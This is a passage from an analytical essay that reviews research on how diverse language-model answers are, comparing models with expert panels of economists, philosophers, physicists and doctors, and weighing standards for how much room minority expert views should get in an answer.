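*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) makes a more demanding comparison, using pairs of answers that respond to the same prompt but express different ideas. Of these pairs, 20 to 32% already scored above 0.8 for similarity. Pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after allowing for the shared prompt. Neither study collected human answers, so we can't say how much of that repetition is specific to models.

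The original paper's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. The paper reported two main groups of responses, one about a river and the other about a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI and labelled what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of responses. A weaver appeared in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket.

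Among responses that chose a single metaphor, the effective number of metaphors was 1.86. The river accounted for 85.1% of these responses, and many rare metaphors shared the rest. An effective number near 2 can result from either an even split between two views or one dominant view with several small rivals, so researchers also need to report the shares. The rare metaphors also have practical value, because a prompt can bring them out. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably made responses more varied.

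Embedding similarity is especially unsuitable for expert disputes because it can be high even when two statements contradict each other. Wright and colleagues give an example in which the sentence "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and its negation have a similarity of 0.94. Papers for B and C may likewise use nearly the same vocabulary to reach opposite conclusions, so a model could replace one with the other without changing the score much.

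### Which topics gain and lose ground

An overall score also can't show which views have disappeared. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) addressed this by tracking how often models mentioned particular solutions to climate change. They wrote 64 versions of a prompt asking for the best or most promising approach in one sentence, and collected 50 answers to each. They then extracted key terms from the answers and sorted them into 48 topics.

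The study compared base and post-trained models from eight open families, including Gemma 3, Llama 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3. Post-training made renewable energy more prominent, and social and political change, alternative economic systems and nuclear energy less prominent. Larger post-trained models gave a narrower range of answers than smaller ones.

The paper reports that renewable energy was about 45 times more likely to appear in answers from large post-trained models than in those from the smaller base models. This figure is a ratio of odds, $p/(1-p)$, rather than probabilities, and it makes the change sound bigger than it is. If 30% of a base model's answers mentioned renewable energy, multiplying the odds by 45 would raise that share to 95%, which is only about three times as high.

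Comparing models with their own base versions helps isolate the effect of post-training, but it doesn't show whether the lost suggestions were any good, as Peter and colleagues acknowledge. Not every loss carried over to other models, either. As a group, Claude Haiku, GPT-5 Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 mentioned nuclear energy much more often than the open post-trained models.

In the invented case, this method would show that reward training multiplied the odds of B by 7.4 and cut the odds of A by 84% and of C by 81%. It would therefore identify which answers became less likely, which an effective number cannot do. Someone would still need to know what experts think to judge whether each drop is an improvement, as it is for A but not for C.

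### Why studies disagree about the trend

Some of the disagreement between the studies is only apparent, because they use different baselines. Recent models can give more diverse answers than older models but still less diverse answers than a web search, a group of invited writers or their own base versions.

The choice between counting claims and comparing embeddings matters more. When Wright and colleagues measured their responses again using average embedding similarity, the effects of retrieval and model size vanished, as did most of the rise in diversity over time, although GPT-5 still stood out. The same texts can therefore support the conclusion that diversity is rising or that little has changed, depending on the measure. For questions about knowledge, counting claims is better because it at least separates a statement from its denial.

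The studies also used different prompts. Wright and colleagues combined answers to 200 different requests about a topic, while Jiang and colleagues repeated the same request 50 times. A model that adapts more to the wording of a request will look more diverse when the requests vary, even if it answers each one the same way every time. Varying the requests gives a closer picture of the answers a population of users would see, while repeating one request shows more clearly how much a model's answers vary when the request stays the same.

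Temperature probably explains little of the disagreement, because these studies mostly used a value of 1. But several also set top-p to 0.9, which keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches 90% and discards the rest. If each position is again treated as one token, A and B together reach only 87.8% in the ideal base model, so C is kept. After reward training, B alone has 91.3%, so the software discards A and C, and the effective number falls from 1.4 to 1. A study using this setting could report that training had eliminated C when the model still gave it a probability of 2.6%.

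Studies of one model at a time can also reach different conclusions from studies of many, because each model's answers may become more varied while the models as a group grow more alike. How much a user gains by switching models depends on the question. For one theorem in the study by Kirsten and colleagues, Gemini models used induction while GPT models used a different theorem, so a student could see two proofs by asking both. In the cleanliness debate, a user who tried all five models would have seen essentially one argument.

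The results on model size may partly reflect the difference between default answers and latent knowledge, since a capable model can have learned more alternatives and still repeat the same answer. Gemini 3 gave the fewest valid names by default, about 1.9 in ten responses, but the most when probed. Qwen 2.5, a model with only 3 billion parameters, gave the most by default (4.0), but 71% of the names it produced when probed were invalid.

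The evidence for rising diversity also ends with GPT-5, released in August 2025. Kim and colleagues tested newer models but no earlier generations, so their results can't show whether the rise has continued.

### Diversity, fidelity and minority coverage

Fidelity compares the spread of a model's answers with the spread of views in a named group, such as a panel of experts. A simple way to measure the mismatch is total variation distance:

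$$TV(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i-q_i|$$

This is the share of answers that would have to change position for the two distributions to match, so 0 means a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. The table applies several measures to the invented case.

| Measure | Ideal base model | After reward training for B | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of A, B and C | 29.3%, 58.5%, 12.2% | 6.2%, 91.3%, 2.6% | 0%, 75%, 25% |
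| Effective number of positions | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Unique rate in samples of five | 16% | 7% | 8% |
| Distance from the experts | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Chance that ten answers include C | 73% | 23% | 94% |

Reward training makes the model's answers less diverse but brings them closer to the experts' views. The base model scores well on diversity partly because almost a third of its answers are A, which no expert holds. Its effective number is even higher than the experts', so a higher effective number is not necessarily better.

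Training improves the overall fidelity score even though C's share of the answers falls by nearly four fifths. A's share moves about 23 percentage points closer to its share among experts, while C's moves about 10 points further away. B goes from 16 points too low to 16 points too high, so its distance from the expert share barely changes.

Diversity measures also ignore which position has which share. If the base model's shares for A and C were swapped, the effective number would still be 2.5, but the distance from the experts would fall from 0.29 to 0.16.

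In real results too, a model can match the balance between two sides but leave out many of the reasons people give for them. When Kim and colleagues asked models for diverse essays on yes-or-no questions, the share supporting the proposition fell from 56.1% to 49.6%, close to the human share of 49.7%. But across all the debates, a typical model given the same instruction still missed about half of the human arguments.

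A total count of claims can also hide whose knowledge is missing. Wright and colleagues checked which of the models' claims also appeared in English and local-language Wikipedia pages about eight countries. For five countries, the claims matching English pages were clearly more diverse than those matching local-language pages, and the reverse was not true for any country. The comparison was between languages rather than areas of expertise, but an overall diversity score would hide the neglect of a school of thought in the same way.

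Researchers need a separate measure of how well models cover minority views. Tests that compare the variance of model answers with that of a panel, or correlate their averages, can miss these views because a small group of dissenters has little effect on either statistic. Researchers could first ask experts to list the serious positions on a question, so that popular errors aren't counted. They could then record how often each position appears in default answers, whether it appears when a user asks for other views, and whether the model describes it accurately.

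Such a measure would also need larger samples than many current studies use. If C appears in 2.6% of answers, there is a 27% chance that 50 independent answers would not include it, and a 7% chance that 100 would not. A researcher with 50 answers could easily conclude that the model had dropped C, even though about one user in 39 would still see it.

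## Comparing models with panels of real experts

To measure fidelity, researchers need to know what the experts think, but nobody has surveyed them on most disputed questions. Economists, philosophers and physicists are partial exceptions, because many of them have answered surveys with fixed questions. Researchers can give a model the same questions and compare its answers with the experts'.

A simulated panel can resemble the real one in some ways but not others. Suppose the experts in the invented case answer two related questions. The 75% who hold B, the majority view, give the B answer to both, and the 25% who hold C, the minority view, give the C answer to both. In the table, a B answer scores 100 and a C answer scores 0.

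| Panel | Average score | Standard deviation | People giving C twice | Answers that match the right person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real experts | 75 | 43 | 25% | 100% |
| Real pairs of answers, dealt out at random | 75 | 43 | 25% | 62.5% |
| Each answer drawn separately | 75 | 43 | 6.25% | 62.5% |
| Everyone scores 75 | 75 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

All three simulated panels have the right average. But drawing each answer separately removes three quarters of the people who consistently hold C, and nobody in the last panel holds either view.

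### Matching the most common vote

In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) compared 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek with the Clark Center's panel of economists (formerly the IGM panel), who vote in regular polls. Their data covers 179 prominent academic economists, 885 propositions and 45,983 responses from November 2011 to January 2026. The prompt told each model that it was an expert academic economist and asked for a vote from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", a sentence or two explaining it, and a confidence rating from 1 to 10. Each model answered each question once, at a temperature of 0.

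The models matched the economists' most common vote on 45.2% (Grok 4.1) to 64.6% (Gemini 3.0 Flash) of questions. Thirteen of the 15 models did better than individual economists, who matched their panel's most common vote only 52.4% of the time, even though their own votes helped to decide it.

A model can score highly on this test while ignoring every minority view. In the invented case, a model that always answered B would score 100%, while one that reproduced the 75/25 split perfectly would score 75%.

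The models almost never voted "strongly agree" (0.1% of votes, against 13.1% of the economists' responses, or 16.0% excluding abstentions). But the overall rates of agreement, counting both "agree" and "strongly agree", were similar, at 60.0% for the models and 56.5% for the economists. The models were "uncertain" about half as often as the economists and disagreed more often, though the models varied greatly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was uncertain on 32.9% of questions and Grok 4.1 on 0.7%.

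Gürdal and Torul suspect that post-training discourages strong answers. A temperature of 0 could also produce this result, because the model then gives only its most likely vote. A model that gave "agree" a 60% chance and "strongly agree" a 40% chance on every question would never output "strongly agree". For the same reason, one answer can't show whether a model would give C a quarter of the time.

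Asking a model the same question repeatedly may not reveal much more variation. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* also asked a model playing various people 100 public-opinion questions, asking each question 50 times per person. In 57% of the person-question combinations, all 50 answers were the same.

### Questions that divide economists

The models' votes were further from the economists' most common vote when the economists disagreed more. On the five-point scale, each extra point in the standard deviation of the economists' votes was associated with 0.43 points more error, and each extra percentage point of "uncertain" votes with 0.008 points more. The models also did worse on recent polls, but about 74% of that trend disappeared once Gürdal and Torul accounted for disagreement and uncertainty. They conclude that models fail on contested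 questions rather than recent ones.

Any respondent would appear to do worse on contested questions under this scoring. Suppose 80% of economists agree with one proposition, 10% strongly agree and 10% are uncertain. On another, 40% agree, 30% are uncertain and 30% disagree. "Agree" is the most common vote on both. A randomly chosen economist is on average 0.2 points away from it on the first question and 0.9 points away on the second, so the error of a model that imitated the panel perfectly would rise by 0.7 points. The estimates above imply that the models' error would rise by only about 0.33 points, less than half as much.

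That comparison rests on two invented questions, and disagreement and uncertainty explain less than a tenth of the variation in the models' errors. Still, the comparison gives some reason to doubt that disagreement among economists increases models' errors more than it would increase an economist's errors on the same test.

The most common vote is also an unstable target when opinion is split. About 43 economists give an opinion on each question. If 40% choose "agree" and 35% choose "uncertain", the count is roughly 17 to 15, and one person switching from "agree" to "uncertain" would produce a tie. Gürdal and Torul acknowledge that on such questions their measure does not distinguish agreeing with the leading view from being correct.

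Comparing pairs avoids this problem because it doesn't require treating any vote as the right answer. Two models gave the same vote 69.4% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for two economists. On the most divisive third of questions, the rates were 61.0% and 31.2%. Two models from the same developer agreed only slightly more often than two from different developers (70.8% against 69.2%), so consulting several companies' models adds little variety.

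Part of the gap arises because models avoid "strongly agree", while two economists who agree with different strength are counted as disagreeing. The correlation between votes is less sensitive to this, and it was also higher for models (0.65) than for economists (0.37). But high agreement between models doesn't prove that any of them fails to represent the minority view. If experts split 75% to 25% between B and C, and every model gave the two answers those same probabilities, the models would all choose B at a temperature of 0, while two randomly chosen experts would agree only 62.5% of the time.

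The polls' published results may also have been in the models' training data. To test for memorisation, the researchers checked whether errors jumped on questions asked just after a model's training data ended. Gemini 1.5 Pro's error rose by 0.21 points, while Claude 3 Haiku's did not rise. Both models are now old, and two conflicting results are weak evidence about the other 13.

Confidence ratings could warn a user that experts disagree, but most users would find these ratings hard to interpret. The models' average confidence was 7.5 out of 10, compared with 5.8 for the economists. The estimates imply that Claude Sonnet 4.6 would lower its confidence by about one point between the two invented questions above, and Grok 4.1 by about 0.3.

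### Reading a vote from the reasons

Because the votes seemed too moderate, Gürdal and Torul also estimated each model's position from its written reasons. They call the method semantic similarity rating. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first wrote five short reference texts for each question, one justifying each possible vote. The researchers then computed embeddings of these texts and of the tested model's reasons. If $c_k$ is the cosine similarity between the reasons and reference text $k$, that vote gets the weight

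$$\pi_k=\frac{e^{c_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{5}e^{c_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is 0.01 and is unrelated to the sampling temperature used for the model's answer. The estimated vote is the average of the votes, numbered from 1 to 5, using these weights.

By this measure, "strongly agree" gets an average weight of 22.3% and "strongly disagree" 13.9%. Gürdal and Torul infer that the models' reasoning shows much more conviction than their votes.

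The low value of $T$ makes the method sensitive to small differences in similarity. Suppose a model's reasons have a similarity of 0.82 to the text for "strongly agree" and 0.80 to the text for "agree". "Strongly agree" then gets $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the weight of "agree". A few emphatic words could account for that difference, and embeddings can be poor at recording even whether a sentence affirms or denies something, as Wright and colleagues' example about Claude Shannon shows. The researchers report that moderate changes to $T$ do not alter their main findings, but that doesn't test whether the similarities measure conviction.

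The estimated votes matched the economists' most common vote on 28.5 to 38.3% of questions, far less often than the votes the models gave. Gürdal and Torul take this as evidence that models often reach the economists' answer by different reasoning. It could equally mean that the method estimates votes poorly from the models' reasons. Its estimates differed from the vote in the same reply by 0.6 to 0.9 points on average. Testing the method on reasons written by economists whose votes are known would help to decide between these explanations.

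Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the models tested, which the researchers acknowledge may favour Anthropic's models on this measure. The weights are not voting probabilities, so a 22.3% weight on "strongly agree" doesn't mean that a model would vote that way in 22.3% of repeated answers.

### Which economists the models agree with

The models were slightly more likely to share a vote with a Nobel laureate than with another economist answering the same question. The difference ranged from 0.7 to 3.0 percentage points and was statistically significant for 13 of the 15 models. Gürdal and Torul suggest that training gives extra weight to the published views of famous economists.

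That is plausible, but laureates might vote with the majority more often, and any model that gives the majority view would then match them more often too. Abstentions could also matter, because the analysis covers all 45,983 responses and no model's vote can match the 17.9% that are abstentions or "no opinion". If models match about half of the votes cast, a group that abstains four percentage points less often would match them about two points more often, even with the same opinions. Unless the researchers handled abstentions separately, this could account for most of the effect.

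A second comparison grouped economists by institution. It counted those at Chicago and the Hoover Institution as "freshwater" and those at Harvard, MIT and Berkeley as "saltwater". The freshwater tradition is the more market-oriented of the two. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 3.8 points more likely to match a freshwater economist than an economist from neither group, and 1.9 points more likely to match a saltwater one. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 1.8 and 1.9. The freshwater figure was higher for 10 of the 15 models.

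The models' written reasons leaned the other way. Claude simulated the views of Daron Acemoglu of MIT and John Cochrane of Hoover. On the 346 questions where the two simulations differed by at least two points, 14 models gave reasons closer to the simulated Acemoglu. Gürdal and Torul propose that the models combine saltwater reasoning with freshwater conclusions. But the differences in voting are small, an economist's employer is a rough guide to their opinions, and the comparison of reasons depends on semantic similarity and Claude's impression of two people. It seems safer to conclude that no lean has been clearly established.

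All 15 models were less likely to match economists who reported more confidence in their answers. The likelihood of a match fell by an average of 1.85 percentage points for each point on the ten-point confidence scale. The researchers explain this by saying that the most confident economists tend to hold minority positions. If so, the supporters of C could be the most confident people on a panel and also the ones a model is least likely to match. But confident economists presumably also choose "strongly agree" more often, which the models almost never do. Repeating the analysis with "agree" and "strongly agree" combined would show how much of the effect comes from which position economists take rather than how strongly they express it.

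### Giving models the profiles of real philosophers

In the economists' study, every model answered as the same anonymous expert. *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* (Shi and Haupt, 2026) instead had each model answer as each of 277 real philosophers. The prompt listed the philosopher's university, doctorate, specialisations and interests, but none of their beliefs. The model then answered 100 questions from the large PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, at a temperature of 0. Shi and Haupt scored the answers from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept) and compared them with the answers the philosophers had given on their public profiles.

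The average variance within a question was 0.062 for the philosophers and between 0.026 and 0.043 for the seven models, so the philosophers' variance was 1.4 to 2.4 times as high. The corresponding standard deviations are about 0.25 for the philosophers and 0.16 to 0.21 for the models, on a scale where neighbouring answers such as "accept" and "lean towards" are 0.25 apart. On ten questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer for every philosopher.

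To interpret these ratios, it helps to split the variance of an answer $Y$ into two parts, using the profile $X$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\operatorname{Var}\bigl(E[Y\mid X]\bigr)+E\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid X)\bigr]$$

Philosophers' answers differ between profiles and also among philosophers with the same profile. At a temperature of 0, a model should give the same answer whenever the profile is the same, so its answers lack the disagreement within each profile, regardless of what the model has learned.

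Profiles probably don't explain most of the variation in real philosophers' answers. In the full PhilPapers survey of 1,785 people, the strongest correlation that Shi and Haupt report between a career detail and a position is 0.29, which accounts for about 8% of the variance. Several details together would explain more, but probably not 42 to 69%, which is the share of human variance that the models produced. The models' answers therefore seem to have varied too little overall and too much with the profile. A researcher who used such a panel in place of philosophers would underestimate disagreement, though the study can't show how much sampling at a higher temperature would help.

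### Specialists who all think alike

The profile's excessive influence is clearest in the simulated specialists. In the full survey, philosophers who specialise in ancient philosophy are 26 percentage points more likely than others to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason. In the models' answers, the average difference was 68.9 points.

Other links seem to have little basis in the survey. Four of the models portrayed philosophers of biology as more likely to hold the biological view of personal identity, on which a person is a living organism and survives as long as that organism does. The difference averaged about 43 points, but the full survey reports no significant effect of this kind. GPT-5.1 likewise linked specialising in logic with logicism, the view that mathematics reduces to logic. Shi and Haupt suggest that the models rely on word associations, which fits both examples.

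The sample of 277 philosophers includes fewer than five of the relevant specialists, so it can't confirm that these effects are spurious. The comparison with the full survey is stronger evidence. Some of the models' strong associations are accurate. In the survey, 77.8% of specialists in the philosophy of religion endorse theism, 60.8 percentage points more than other philosophers, and GPT-5.1 reproduced a strong link between that specialty and theism.

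This kind of stereotyping could hide a minority view within a speciality. If most specialists in a field hold one view, a model that plays each of them separately may give that view every time, and the different names and universities would make the answers look like independent agreement.

### How one view goes with another

Philosophers' positions on different questions are related. For example, those who think the mind is physical tend to be atheists. Shi and Haupt calculated the correlation between each pair of questions and compared the models' correlations with the philosophers'. A score of 1 would mean that the same pairs were related to the same degree. The models scored between 0.04 and 0.16, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest.

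Missing data makes these scores look worse than they are. The philosophers left 80.9% of the possible answers blank, so about 53 people answered the average question. The number who answered both questions in a typical pair would be about ten if the gaps were independent, and about 53 if the same people answered everything. Correlations from such small groups are very noisy.

If the true correlations are typically about 0.15 in size, even a model that got every one exactly right would score only about 0.4 with ten people per pair, or 0.7 with 53. A realistic target is therefore below 1, but the models still fall well short of it.

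Missing answers could also bias the variances. People probably skip questions they have no firm opinion on, which would make those who do answer look more divided than the whole group. The models left 30 to 64% of the answers blank, and they answered many questions that the real philosopher had skipped. It would be fairer to compare only the questions that both the philosopher and the model answered. The sample also has too many North Americans (73.8%, against 50.4% in the full survey).

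Principal component analysis is another way to compare the structure of disagreement. It finds the weighted combination of questions that captures the most variation in answers, then the next best combination, and so on. If philosophers split into the same two camps on every question, the first component would capture nearly all the variation. For the real philosophers, the first component captured 7.5% and the first six together captured 22.4%. For the models, the first six captured 28 to 34%, so a simulated philosopher's view on one question predicts their other views better than a real philosopher's does.

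This is Shi and Haupt's evidence that models "over-correlate" opinions. They also find that the models' components group questions by topic, such as consciousness, whereas the philosophers' first component spans several fields. This second finding is less secure because the components come from the same noisy correlations. The paper gives two lists of the five questions that matter most to the philosophers' first component, and the lists share only two questions.

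The researchers then tried to improve Llama 3.1 8B by direct preference optimisation on 3,434 answers from an earlier survey. Each training example marked a philosopher's real answer as preferred to its opposite. After training, the measured divergence between the model's overall distribution of correlations and the philosophers' fell by 60%. But the match for individual pairs of questions barely improved (from 0.06 to 0.08), the variance within questions fell from 0.042 to 0.028, and the model gave the same answer for everyone on 15 questions.

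Shi and Haupt mention overfitting and limited data as possible reasons. The training data also lacked the philosophers' career details. If 70% of the examples for a question say "accept" and nothing in the prompt identifies the other 30%, training will make "accept" more likely for every simulated philosopher, and at a temperature of 0 they will all accept. C would disappear from a simulated panel in this way even though its supporters' answers were in the training set.

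### Physicists with the right average

In *Can Machines Philosophize?*, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) report a more favourable result. They used a survey by Henne and colleagues in which 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science rated 30 statements from 0 to 100. The main dispute was between scientific realism, which holds that successful theories describe the world at least approximately as it is, and instrumentalism, which treats theories as tools for prediction. GPT-3.5-turbo rated the same statements in the role of each of the 535 respondents. OpenAI released the model before the survey came out, so it can't have memorised the results.

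The average human and machine ratings of a statement differed by 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. The differences for physicists were similar with GPT-4 (8.6) and GPT-5-nano (8.5). The largest gap, 24.6 points, was on a statement that general relativity is a tool rather than the revelation of an underlying order of nature. These figures would have been easier to judge against a simple baseline, such as giving every statement the same rating.

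The prompt for a physicist gave the person's field, years of experience and whether the work was theoretical or experimental, basic or applied, but no philosophical beliefs. The prompt for a philosopher stated the person's position in this debate, such as structural realism. Matching the physicists' average is therefore the more interesting result, because the model had to supply the views itself. Its averages were no closer for the philosophers, even with their positions in the prompt, though the two groups also differ in other ways.

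Pizzochero and Dellaferrera note that the model gave different answers for philosophers with the same stated position, and infer that it responded to more than that position. But their example prompt for a philosopher contains only the stated position, so random sampling might explain the differences.

The model reproduced the spread of the ratings much less accurately than the average. The standard deviation of the human ratings was on average 14.7 points higher than the model's for physicists and 12.2 points higher for philosophers. The model's ratings clustered around a middle value, while people's were either spread across the whole scale or bunched near one end. The model's pattern is closer to the panel in which everyone scores 75 than to a real division between two camps. The researchers think a human judge would probably fail to tell the two populations apart, but a judge who saw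 the full distributions would have a good chance of doing so. They also acknowledge that the match for individual people can be limited.

The simulated experts' answers seemed more coherent than those of the real experts. The study's coherence score is 50 minus the standard deviation of a respondent's ratings, after reversing the ratings of instrumentalist statements so that a high number always favours realism. The score was 7.7 points higher for the simulated physicists than for the real ones, and 5.0 points higher for the simulated philosophers.

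Mild answers raise this score, as do consistent ones. Someone who rates four statements at 100 and a fifth at 20 has a standard deviation of 32 and a coherence of 18. Someone who alternates between 60 and 70 has a coherence of about 45, despite having hardly any position. A model that avoids the ends of the scale will therefore look coherent. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera remark, to be deliberately provocative, that machines might be better philosophers than humans, but the narrow range of the models' ratings may be enough to explain the result.

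### Panels of doctors

Doctors often use formal panels to settle questions that trials have not answered. In a Delphi study, experts rate a list of statements, usually over several anonymous rounds. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* repeated a pathology Delphi study with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3. It counted a question as having consensus if the middle half of the ratings lay within one point of each other. The 24 pathologists reached consensus on 141 of 180 questions. Each model answered five versions of the prompt and reached consensus on more questions, with GPT-4 at a temperature of 0 reaching it on 179.

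The pathologists could not agree on the remaining 39 questions, which makes them the important ones here. Even at a temperature of 1, GPT-4's repeated answers agreed on 37 of the 39, and Llama 3's agreed on 36. Some narrowing is unsurprising when one model prompted five times is compared with a panel of 24 people, and all three models are old. But anyone who treated agreement between repeated answers as a sign of medical consensus would have been wrong about nearly all of these questions.

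Other studies suggest that models can roughly identify expert consensus. *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* compared several models with the St. Gallen 2025 panel on early breast cancer. The models' first choices matched the panel's on 54 to 64% of questions, similar to the results for economists. Counting a match with either of a model's top two choices raised agreement to 77 to 89%. That measure is generous, since two different random guesses on a three-option question would include the panel's choice two thirds of the time.

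İyigün, Dünki and colleagues found in *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery* that models ranked items in roughly the same order as an international panel of experts. But the models could not reliably separate the items the panel endorsed from those it disputed, mainly because they rated everything too favourably. If a model rates an endorsed item at 95 and one that most experts reject at 85, the order is right, but a reader can't tell from the 85 that most experts reject the second item.

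*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) is the most direct test of spread. It asked models for repeated decisions on clinical cases and compared them with the decisions of a panel of physicians. Repeated answers from one model did not reproduce the physicians' range of recommendations. The correlation between how much a model's decisions varied on a case and how much the physicians disagreed about it averaged −0.005, and ranged from −0.18 to 0.29 across models. A doctor who got the same recommendation every time they asked would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether colleagues would agree with it.

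## How much room a minority expert view should get, and ways to give it

A model that gives every doctor the majority recommendation hides how divided the profession is, but it may still give the best advice available. People disagree about which matters more. In the invented case, most experts hold B, a minority of experts hold C, and the popular view A has no expert support. The question is how much of an answer should go to C.

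### The case for breadth

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people approach full knowledge of a subject only by hearing what "persons of every variety of opinion" say about it. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) uses this argument against the narrowing effect of language models. In a related argument about science, the philosopher Helen Longino held that researchers rely on background assumptions they may not notice, and that critics who don't share those assumptions are best placed to expose them.

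Sourati and colleagues write that groups whose members reason differently consistently outperform groups of the most able individuals. They cite a 2004 paper by Hong and Page, which analyses a mathematical model and simulated problem solvers. It shows that diversity can beat ability under certain conditions, but not that it usually does so among people. Sourati and colleagues also acknowledge that people who think differently find it harder to communicate and coordinate.

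Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, reject the common assumption that disagreement matters only on subjective questions, and give four reasons to value it on factual ones too. People from different backgrounds bring different knowledge, and they share more of it when they expect others to disagree. Members of marginalised groups may understand aspects of their own circumstances that outsiders miss. People who disagree look for new evidence and check each other's, which can stop a group from dismissing a minority view too early. Finally, disagreement among informed people is itself a reason to be less confident, and a user who reads only one view can't tell a field that splits 75/25 from a unanimous one.

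Fazelpour and Fleisher write about the people who build and test AI systems, and their argument is weaker when applied to a model's answers. Much of the benefit of debate comes from people who believe a position and work to defend it, and a paragraph about C adds no new research supporting C. Mill wanted people to hear opinions from those who held them, so his argument supports sending users to C's own papers at least as much as summarizing them. Fazelpour and Fleisher also value only "relevant" disagreement, so their argument doesn't automatically give A a place.

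### The case for convergence

Skeptical Science's *Consensus machines*, a November 2025 essay by the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, welcomes models that stick to the scientific mainstream. Hausfather noticed that when people on X ask xAI's Grok to settle arguments about climate change or vaccines, it usually gives the scientifically accurate answer. Sceptics using a search engine can scroll down to a page that agrees with them, but a model gives a single answer, usually a mainstream one. Hausfather hopes this will give people a shared set of facts again, but he worries that companies could build models to suit particular ideologies.

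The essay gives examples rather than measurements, but Cheon supports part of it. Cheon found no false balance when sceptics asked three small models a single question about climate change. False balance, which presents a settled question as a two-sided debate, is harmful because it makes the public less aware that experts agree, according to the science communication research Cheon cites.

The weakness of Hausfather's argument is that a model's consensus may not match the experts' consensus. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) calls it lucky that models mostly give mainstream answers, and attributes this to the mainstream's dominance of online text in technical fields. In the invented case, A dominates the text before filtering. In the same study, most model answers about an unusual gravitational-wave signal blandly described how detectors work. Some made bizarre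 suggestions that ignored facts anyone in the field knows, such as that a large detector can't be turned to face another way.

### A settled question and an open one

On a settled question, such as whether people are warming the climate, the case for convergence is strong, and an answer should state the finding plainly. Mill's argument is still a reason to mention the main objections, because people understand a finding better once they know how its supporters answer criticism. But the answer can explain each objection together with the reply, without treating the objection as a rival position.

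On an open question, the same concern for accuracy supports including C. If a quarter of the field holds C, an answer that presents B as settled misleads the public about expert opinion, just as false balance does. Both arguments therefore allow an answer to omit A and mention C. Telling A and C apart is harder, because supporters of a popular error often describe it as a suppressed expert view, and a real minority view can look like a popular error to people outside the field. People who worry more about spreading misinformation will demand more proof that C is serious than people who worry more about losing a correct idea.

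### Four standards for dividing an answer

The table shows how a 400-word answer might divide its space under four standards. The third standard depends on who judges what is reasonable.

| Standard | A, popular view | B, majority expert view | C, minority expert view |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to experts | 0 | 300 | 100 |
| In proportion to evidence | 0 | 240 | 160 |
| Every reasonable view, as judged by experts | 0 | 200 | 200 |
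| Every reasonable view, as judged by the public too | 133 | 133 | 133 |
| One answer, with its dissent named | 0 | 340 | 60 |

Giving each view space in proportion to the number of experts who hold it is simple if someone has surveyed the field, but it leaves a small minority little room even if it is correct. If experts split 99 to 1, the dissenters would get four words of a 400-word answer. A developer could instead apply the proportions across answers, which is called distributional pluralism. If experts split 75 to 25, 75% of users would read only the majority view and 25% would read only the minority view. This suits a simulated survey but works poorly for advice, because a quarter of users would never hear what most experts think.

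The evidence row assumes that B and C start out equally likely, two independent studies each favour B by a factor of three, and a larger study favours C by a factor of six. The odds are then nine to six in favour of B, or 60/40. If the study favouring C were stronger, this standard could give C more space than B even though C has fewer supporters. None of the other standards allows that. But someone has to weigh the evidence, and a model told to do so might just favour prestigious institutions.

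Overton pluralism means including every reasonable view. The definition only requires each view to appear, so the equal shares in the table are an assumption. A is popular enough to count as reasonable, unless experts alone decide what is reasonable. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the set of views to include depends on who proposes them and judges them defensible. It suggests allowing a different set of reasonable views for each reference group.

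An answer that names its dissent recommends B, then gives a rough idea of who disagrees, how many they are and why. Every reader learns that C exists and what to look up. But the answer leaves out most of the argument for C, and this approach doesn't help when experts split evenly, because there is no obvious main answer. It seems the best default for the 75/25 split in the invented case, because it needs only a rough idea of expert opinion and avoids giving a small minority the same standing as the majority.

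### Scoring how many views an answer covers

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured coverage with 1,208 people in the United States, 60 questions about values and politics, and eight models. Each participant wrote their own view on three questions, voted on other people's statements, and rated how well each model's answer represented their view. The researchers used the votes to group participants into viewpoints. An answer covers a viewpoint if the people who hold it give an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. The score is the fraction of viewpoints covered:

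$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{viewpoints covered}}{\text{all viewpoints found}}$$

The average score was 0.39. Answers that covered exactly one viewpoint per question would average 0.169, so each question had about six viewpoints, and a typical answer covered a little over two.

A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it. This would be a bad measure for expert questions if the weights came from the public. Suppose the public splits 60/30/10 between A, B and C. An answer that gives only A scores 0.6, while one that gives B and C scores 0.4. Without weights, they score 0.33 and 0.67. Poole-Dayan and colleagues chose questions that need no specialist knowledge, so their results can't show how well models cover expert views.

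In the same study, models with better coverage tended to seem more politically slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and perceived neutrality. This is weak evidence of a trade-off because it comes from only seven models and 15 questions.

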